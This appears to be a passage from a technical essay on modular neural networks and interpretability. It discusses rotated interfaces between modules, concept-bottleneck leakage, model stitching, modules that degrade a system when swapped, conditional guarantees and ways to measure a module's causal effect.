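The structure of code written by people can also depart from the structure of the problem. Jackson (2026), in *modularity in software*, calls this conflation when one module handles two functions and fragmentation when one function is spread over two modules. The flexible count module in Subramanian and colleagues' experiments is an example of both, because it could count objects and also do part of the work of recognising them.

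If a module does two jobs, an analyst can describe both. But if a function is spread over two modules, even a thorough study of either one alone may never reveal it.

The premise that a module does the same thing everywhere is harder to judge. A module with frozen weights, like those in PathNet, always gives the same output for the same input, but in a new setting it can receive inputs that the analyst's description doesn't cover. Sharing a module between tasks is not evidence that it does the same job in both, and in PathNet the amount of overlap did not predict how much faster the network learned the second task.

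A module can also be reusable even if no one can describe what it does. Pfeiffer and colleagues point out that skills learned end to end from a mixture of tasks are often hard to interpret, even though a network can recombine them for new tasks and update each one locally.

### Rotating an interface

Even if every module did one job in every setting, its output could still be unreadable. Suppose module A outputs the number of dogs and the number of cats in a picture, and module B decides whether there are more dogs than cats. B multiplies the dog count by 1 and the cat count by −1, adds the results, and answers "yes" if the total is above zero.

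Now change the last weights in A so that its output rotates by about 53 degrees:

first number = 0.6 × dogs − 0.8 × cats

second number = 0.8 × dogs + 0.6 × cats

To undo the rotation, change B's weights from 1 and −1 to 1.4 and 0.2.

| Picture | A's original output | B's total | A's rotated output | B's total with the new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dogs, 1 cat | (2, 1) | 1 | (0.4, 2.2) | 1 |
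| 1 dog, 2 cats | (1, 2) | −1 | (−1, 2) | −1 |
| 3 dogs, no cats | (3, 0) | 3 | (1.8, 2.4) | 3 |

The system behaves exactly as before on every possible picture. In general, if B starts by multiplying its input *x* by a matrix *W*, and *R* is the rotation, then

(*WR*⁻¹)(*Rx*) = *Wx*

An analyst who still reads A's first number as the number of dogs will get 0.4 dogs for the first picture and −1 for the second. A's output still contains all the information, but recovering it requires either pictures with known numbers of dogs and cats or examining B. The format is consistent, so even if Ruthenis is right that modules settle on a consistent format, the analyst might still be unable to read it.

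Training on the final answer doesn't favour the readable version, because both versions have the same loss. An ordinary penalty on squared weights doesn't favour it either, since 1² + (−1)² and 1.4² + 0.2² both equal 2.

The trick depends on A ending with a linear step and B beginning with one. If A changed negative numbers to zero before passing them on, the −1 in the second row would be lost, and B could not always undo the rotation.

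Transformers have the same freedom in the list of numbers that they keep for each token. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves that when the input to a transformer block is rotated, the block's weights can be adjusted so that it produces its original output, rotated. *ARO* (2026) adds that the whole model's behaviour stays the same only if all the matrices that read from or write to the list rotate together, from the first layer to the last. Rotating a single expert's output alone would therefore change the model's behaviour, because the expert adds its output to a list that many other parts also use.

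### Giving an interface a fixed meaning

Attaching the interface to a fixed component can rule out such rotations. For example, if B's weights are fixed at 1 and −1, A can't use the rotated format. But A could still output (2, 1), (1, 0) or (11, 10) for the first picture, because B uses only the difference between the two numbers. A second fixed module that outputs the number of dogs would remove this freedom too. The fixed "and" and "or" operations in Mascharka and colleagues' network constrain the attention maps in a similar way.

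Another is supervision. If training penalizes any difference between A's first number and the true number of dogs, the rotated version gets a higher loss. This requires labels, and the penalty has to stay in place for as long as A keeps training.

The designer can also train A separately on labelled pictures, freeze it, and then train B, so B has to use A's format. This works because A has a target that people chose. If neither network has such a target, training them separately doesn't give them a common format.

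McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, found this with nine copies of a 70-million-parameter language model, each trained from a different random start. A sparse autoencoder trained on one copy reconstructed another copy's activations less accurately than always guessing their average. After McCann used one batch of activations to fit a single rotation between the two copies, the autoencoder came within 0.025 of its score on the original copy, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

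McCann concludes that the copies compute the same function in coordinates that differ by a random rotation. But when each copy had its own autoencoder, 98% of the dictionary entries had a reasonably close match in the other copy's dictionary. This fits poorly with a random rotation, which should have turned those entries too. The reconstruction test is more direct evidence that the copies are incompatible without the fitted rotation, but it seems less certain that the rotation is random.

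McCann also froze the same input and output weights in every copy of a much smaller model, but the interiors still differed by a large rotation. Steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour, transferred cleanly between copies only for directions fixed by the shared output weights. This resembles the toy example, where a fixed B determined only the difference between the two numbers.

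Real networks don't necessarily use scrambled coordinates. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes that some axes become special in practice even when the function doesn't require it, an effect that earlier researchers attributed to Adam, the most common training method. The thought experiment shows only that a network can give good answers without a readable interface.

### Extra information in named outputs

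Supervision can tie each number to a named concept, but the number may still carry other information. The clearest evidence comes from concept bottleneck models. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes these as an encoder, which scores the input on each human-labelled concept, followed by a classifier, which predicts the answer from those scores.

Suppose one of the concepts is "red wings", and two species of bird have them. The encoder might output 0.99 for one species and 0.90 for the other. Both scores count as "yes", so the encoder has perfect accuracy on this concept. But the classifier can use the difference to tell the species apart, and a person who reads only that the bird has red wings will miss the information that decided the answer.

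Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of it as

*I*(*Ĉ*; *Y*) > *I*(*C*; *Y*)

where *Ĉ* is the encoder's representation of a concept, *C* is the true concept label, *Y* is the answer and *I* is mutual information. The representation then says more about the answer than the concept itself does. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) calls leakage the most fundamental drawback of learning concepts from labels.

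*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage is easy to miss because it doesn't directly harm performance. Its test ranks the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the answer, then trains a simple classifier on the scores for the least relevant ones. If this classifier does better than the same one trained on those concepts' true labels, the scores are leaking.

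*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a different test, in which the researchers shuffled the concept labels among the training images and retrained each model. The shuffled labels contained no information about the picture or the answer, so any accuracy above guessing must come from leakage. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage in this test or in a second one. LF-CBM, another design, leaked strongly because its classifier used information about the answer contained in the exact values of the concept scores. It is therefore possible for a named interface to carry only the information its names suggest, but this has to be tested.

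### Swapping modules between networks

Module swapping tests whether two networks share an interface. The tester freezes the lower layers of one trained network and the upper layers of another, then joins them. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) calls the first part the source and the second the receiver. Most experiments put a small adapter, called a stitching layer, between them. The adapter can be trained to reproduce the activations that the receiver normally gets, or trained using only the final answer. A successful swap is weaker evidence of a shared interface when the adapter has more freedom.

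| What joins the two parts | What a successful swap suggests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | They share an interface, including its coordinates |
| A rotation fitted to the activations | They use similar activations in different coordinates |
| A layer trained on the final answer | The source has information that the receiver can use |

With trained adapters, the results are often very good. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021), Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak measured how much more error the combined network had than the receiver's original network. They found that networks were compatible even when they differed in random start, data sample or training task. Lower layers trained on more data could also improve a network that received them. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) reports nearly perfect swaps between networks trained on the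 same images. Swaps between a network trained on general photographs and one trained on faces also worked well, especially at the lower layers.

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, give a reason for caution. In small image classifiers, they used an adapter to join a late layer of one network to a much earlier layer of another, and still got high accuracy even though the two layers should be doing quite different work. They suspect that the adapter finds some input that leads the second network to the right answers, rather than reproducing the input that network normally receives. For instance, if the first network has already identified a dog, the adapter may only need to find a pattern that makes the second network answer "dog".

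Swapping parts between networks without an adapter is a stricter test, and networks usually need preparation to pass it. *Towards Reusable Network Components by Learning Compatible Representations* (2020) counts two networks as compatible if their recombined parts do significantly better than chance with no further training. The researchers linked the training of the two networks so that their lower layers would produce compatible features, and found that this need not reduce performance on the original tasks.

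*Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) changes the interface instead. It describes each input by how similar its activations are to those of a fixed set of reference examples. A rotation doesn't change these similarities. In the dogs and cats example, the scalar product of the first two outputs is 4 both before and after the rotation. Upper layers trained on such descriptions worked with lower layers from separately trained networks, including networks of different designs, without further training.

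These results seem to make the analyst's task easier in one respect, since separately trained networks often contain similar information. But they don't show that the modules in either network each do one describable job, because two networks could share an interface that no person can interpret.

### Parts that fail together

Simon wrote that inferring the properties of a complex system as a whole is not trivial, even for someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction. *Simon on complexity* (2013) goes further and argues that hierarchy and near-decomposability are a significantly incomplete account of complexity in societies.

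Modules can pass their own tests and still work badly together. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) studied the kind of system a self-driving car might use. One model estimates depth from a pair of cameras, and separate detectors use its estimates to find cars and pedestrians. They replaced the depth model with one that was more accurate on its own test, then retrained the detectors to use it.

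| Measure | Old depth model | New depth model |
|---|---|---|
| Depth model's own error (lower is better) | 1.28 | 1.21 |
| Finding cars, detector 1 (higher is better) | 39.9 | 38.8 |
| Finding cars, detector 2 | 33.6 | 32.8 |
| Finding pedestrians, detector 1 | 34.4 | 27.6 |
| Finding pedestrians, detector 2 | 43.0 | 43.1 |

The new depth model was better at short distances but worse at long ones, where most of the cars were. The pedestrians that counted in the test were all within 20 metres, where the new model was better, but the detectors had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose outlines were now noisier. When Wu and colleagues trained the detectors only on nearby pedestrians, the new model raised detector 1's score from 30.5 to 34.2.

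A better module can also harm a system by making the same mistakes as another module. Suppose that out of 100 messages, 70 are genuine, 20 are scams in pictures and 10 are scams in links. One filter catches only the link scams and is right about 80 messages. Another catches only the picture scams and is right about 90. A system that rejects whatever either filter flags gets all 100 right. Replacing the first filter with a copy of the second raises that module's score from 80 to 90, but lowers the system's score from 100 to 90. Retraining the step that combines the filters' outputs can't help, because both filters now give the same output for link scams as for genuine messages.

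*An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* criticises judging updates by overall performance alone, because an update can improve the average and still introduce new errors that harm the systems depending on it.

### Conditional guarantees

Programmers avoid many of these failures in conventional software by specifying what each module must do. Wu and colleagues point out that learned models usually have no explicit specification. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* similarly argues that strict boundaries are hard to enforce when nobody can prescribe a component's intended behaviour.

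A useful specification would have the form "if the input meets this condition, the output meets that one". The depth model's specification might be that, in daylight, every estimate for an object within 20 metres is correct to within half a metre. The pedestrian detector's might be that it finds every pedestrian within 20 metres if the depth estimates are that accurate. If both specifications hold, the system finds every pedestrian within 20 metres in daylight.

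The two guarantees can be combined because the first covers everything the second requires. If the depth model were guaranteed to be accurate only to within one metre, the analyst would know exactly where the argument failed. A new depth model could safely replace the old one as long as it met the same guarantee, whatever its average score.

Such a guarantee is difficult to prove for a learned detector because it has to cover every input that meets the condition. A statistical version is easier to obtain but also easier to misuse. If one module fails on at most 1% of inputs and the next on at most 2%, the system should fail on at most 3%, but only if the 2% was measured on the kind of input that the first module produces. Otherwise the bound may not hold, because the first module might send the second one mostly hard cases.

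Wu and colleagues suggest weaker constraints. One is to calibrate a model's outputs, so that events it rates as 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Another is whitening, which gives a module's features a standard spread and removes the correlations between them. Either could make replacements less disruptive. But whitening wouldn't make an interface readable, because whitened features are still white after they are rotated.

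### Why joint training blurs the boundaries

An obvious objection to all these constraints is that training the parts together improves the system, even though it blurs the boundaries between them. Suppose a cleaning robot has one module that models the world and another that contains its goals. If the modules train together, the world model can learn to leave out the colour of the furniture and distinguish many kinds of dirt. The robot then works better, but its world model now contains some of its goals. A planner trained on signals from the goal module can similarly pick up habits that reflect those goals. An analyst who looked for the robot's goals only in the goal module would miss part of them.

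Some modular proposals allow this kind of mixing. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes an agent with separate modules for tasks such as estimating costs and choosing actions. The gradient of the cost can flow back through the other modules for planning, reasoning or learning. Planning a single action with this gradient need not change any weights, but learning from it can let the cost influence what every other module represents.

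The designer can block the gradient at an interface, limit what the interface carries, or supervise the modules on each side, but these measures can reduce performance. *Decomposing agency* predicts that arbitrary combinations of parts will work less well than parts that have adapted to each other, though it is hard to say by how much. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* describes designs that pass unlabelled activations to the classifier alongside the concepts. Restricting the classifier to the concepts alone can substantially reduce its performance.

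These constraints don't always reduce accuracy much. Subramanian and colleagues' most faithful network lost only a little, and Mascharka and colleagues' final network, with its cleaner maps, lost none. But the constraints worked on tasks where people already knew the right steps. If nobody knows how to divide a task, the designer may impose the wrong boundary and lose accuracy without getting modules that anyone can understand.

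### What an analyst can still do

Some analysis by parts is still possible when one of the premises fails. With hard routing, an analyst can record which modules ran. The others can't have computed any part of the answer, which may rule out most of the network, even if nobody knows what the remaining modules do. Soft routing helps less, because every module contributes something.

The analyst can also measure a module's causal effect by replacing its output with its average value and recording how the answer changes. This test works equally well on rotated outputs, so it doesn't require a readable interface. Quicker estimates of the effect can be unreliable. McCann compared the measured effects of replacing components in five small trained models with a common quick estimate based on the gradient, and found a negative correlation in three of the models. Near the end of training the gradient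 is small and noisy, so it is a poor guide to the effect of a large change. A slower method, which adds up gradients along the path from the average value to the real one, matched the measurements almost perfectly. On a 70-million-parameter language model, the correlations with the measured effects were 0.05 for the quick method and 0.98 for the slower one.

Salatiello lists six operations that engineers value in modular systems, including substituting a part, excluding it and porting it to another system. These three can succeed without anyone knowing how the part works, as long as its replacement or its new surroundings fit the interface.

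Some researchers create modules of this kind from networks that had none. *What if a neural network were built from parts you could reuse* (2026), a research group's summary of its own work, describes a 2020 method that splits a trained classifier into one module per class. The modules could be reused and swapped without retraining, and matched the original network's accuracy. The group later extended the method to convolutional and recurrent networks, making it possible to add a language to a translation model by adding a module. If a classifier keeps getting one class wrong, its developers can trace the fault to that class's module and replace the module.

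*DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (2024) presents MODA, a method of training a network so that developers can later split it into modules for separate classes. These modules work in new combinations without further training, whereas an earlier method has to retrain each combination to recover its accuracy. The researchers argue that this retraining hides the modules' own quality, so it can make them look better than they are. MODA's modules share many weights in the early layers and far fewer in the deeper ones, so changing an early weight to repair one class could affect several others.

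Each of these modules goes all the way from the pixels to one possible answer, unlike a module that performs a single step such as finding the dogs or comparing two numbers. Replacing a module can correct the network's mistakes about a class, but the developers may still not know why the old module made them.
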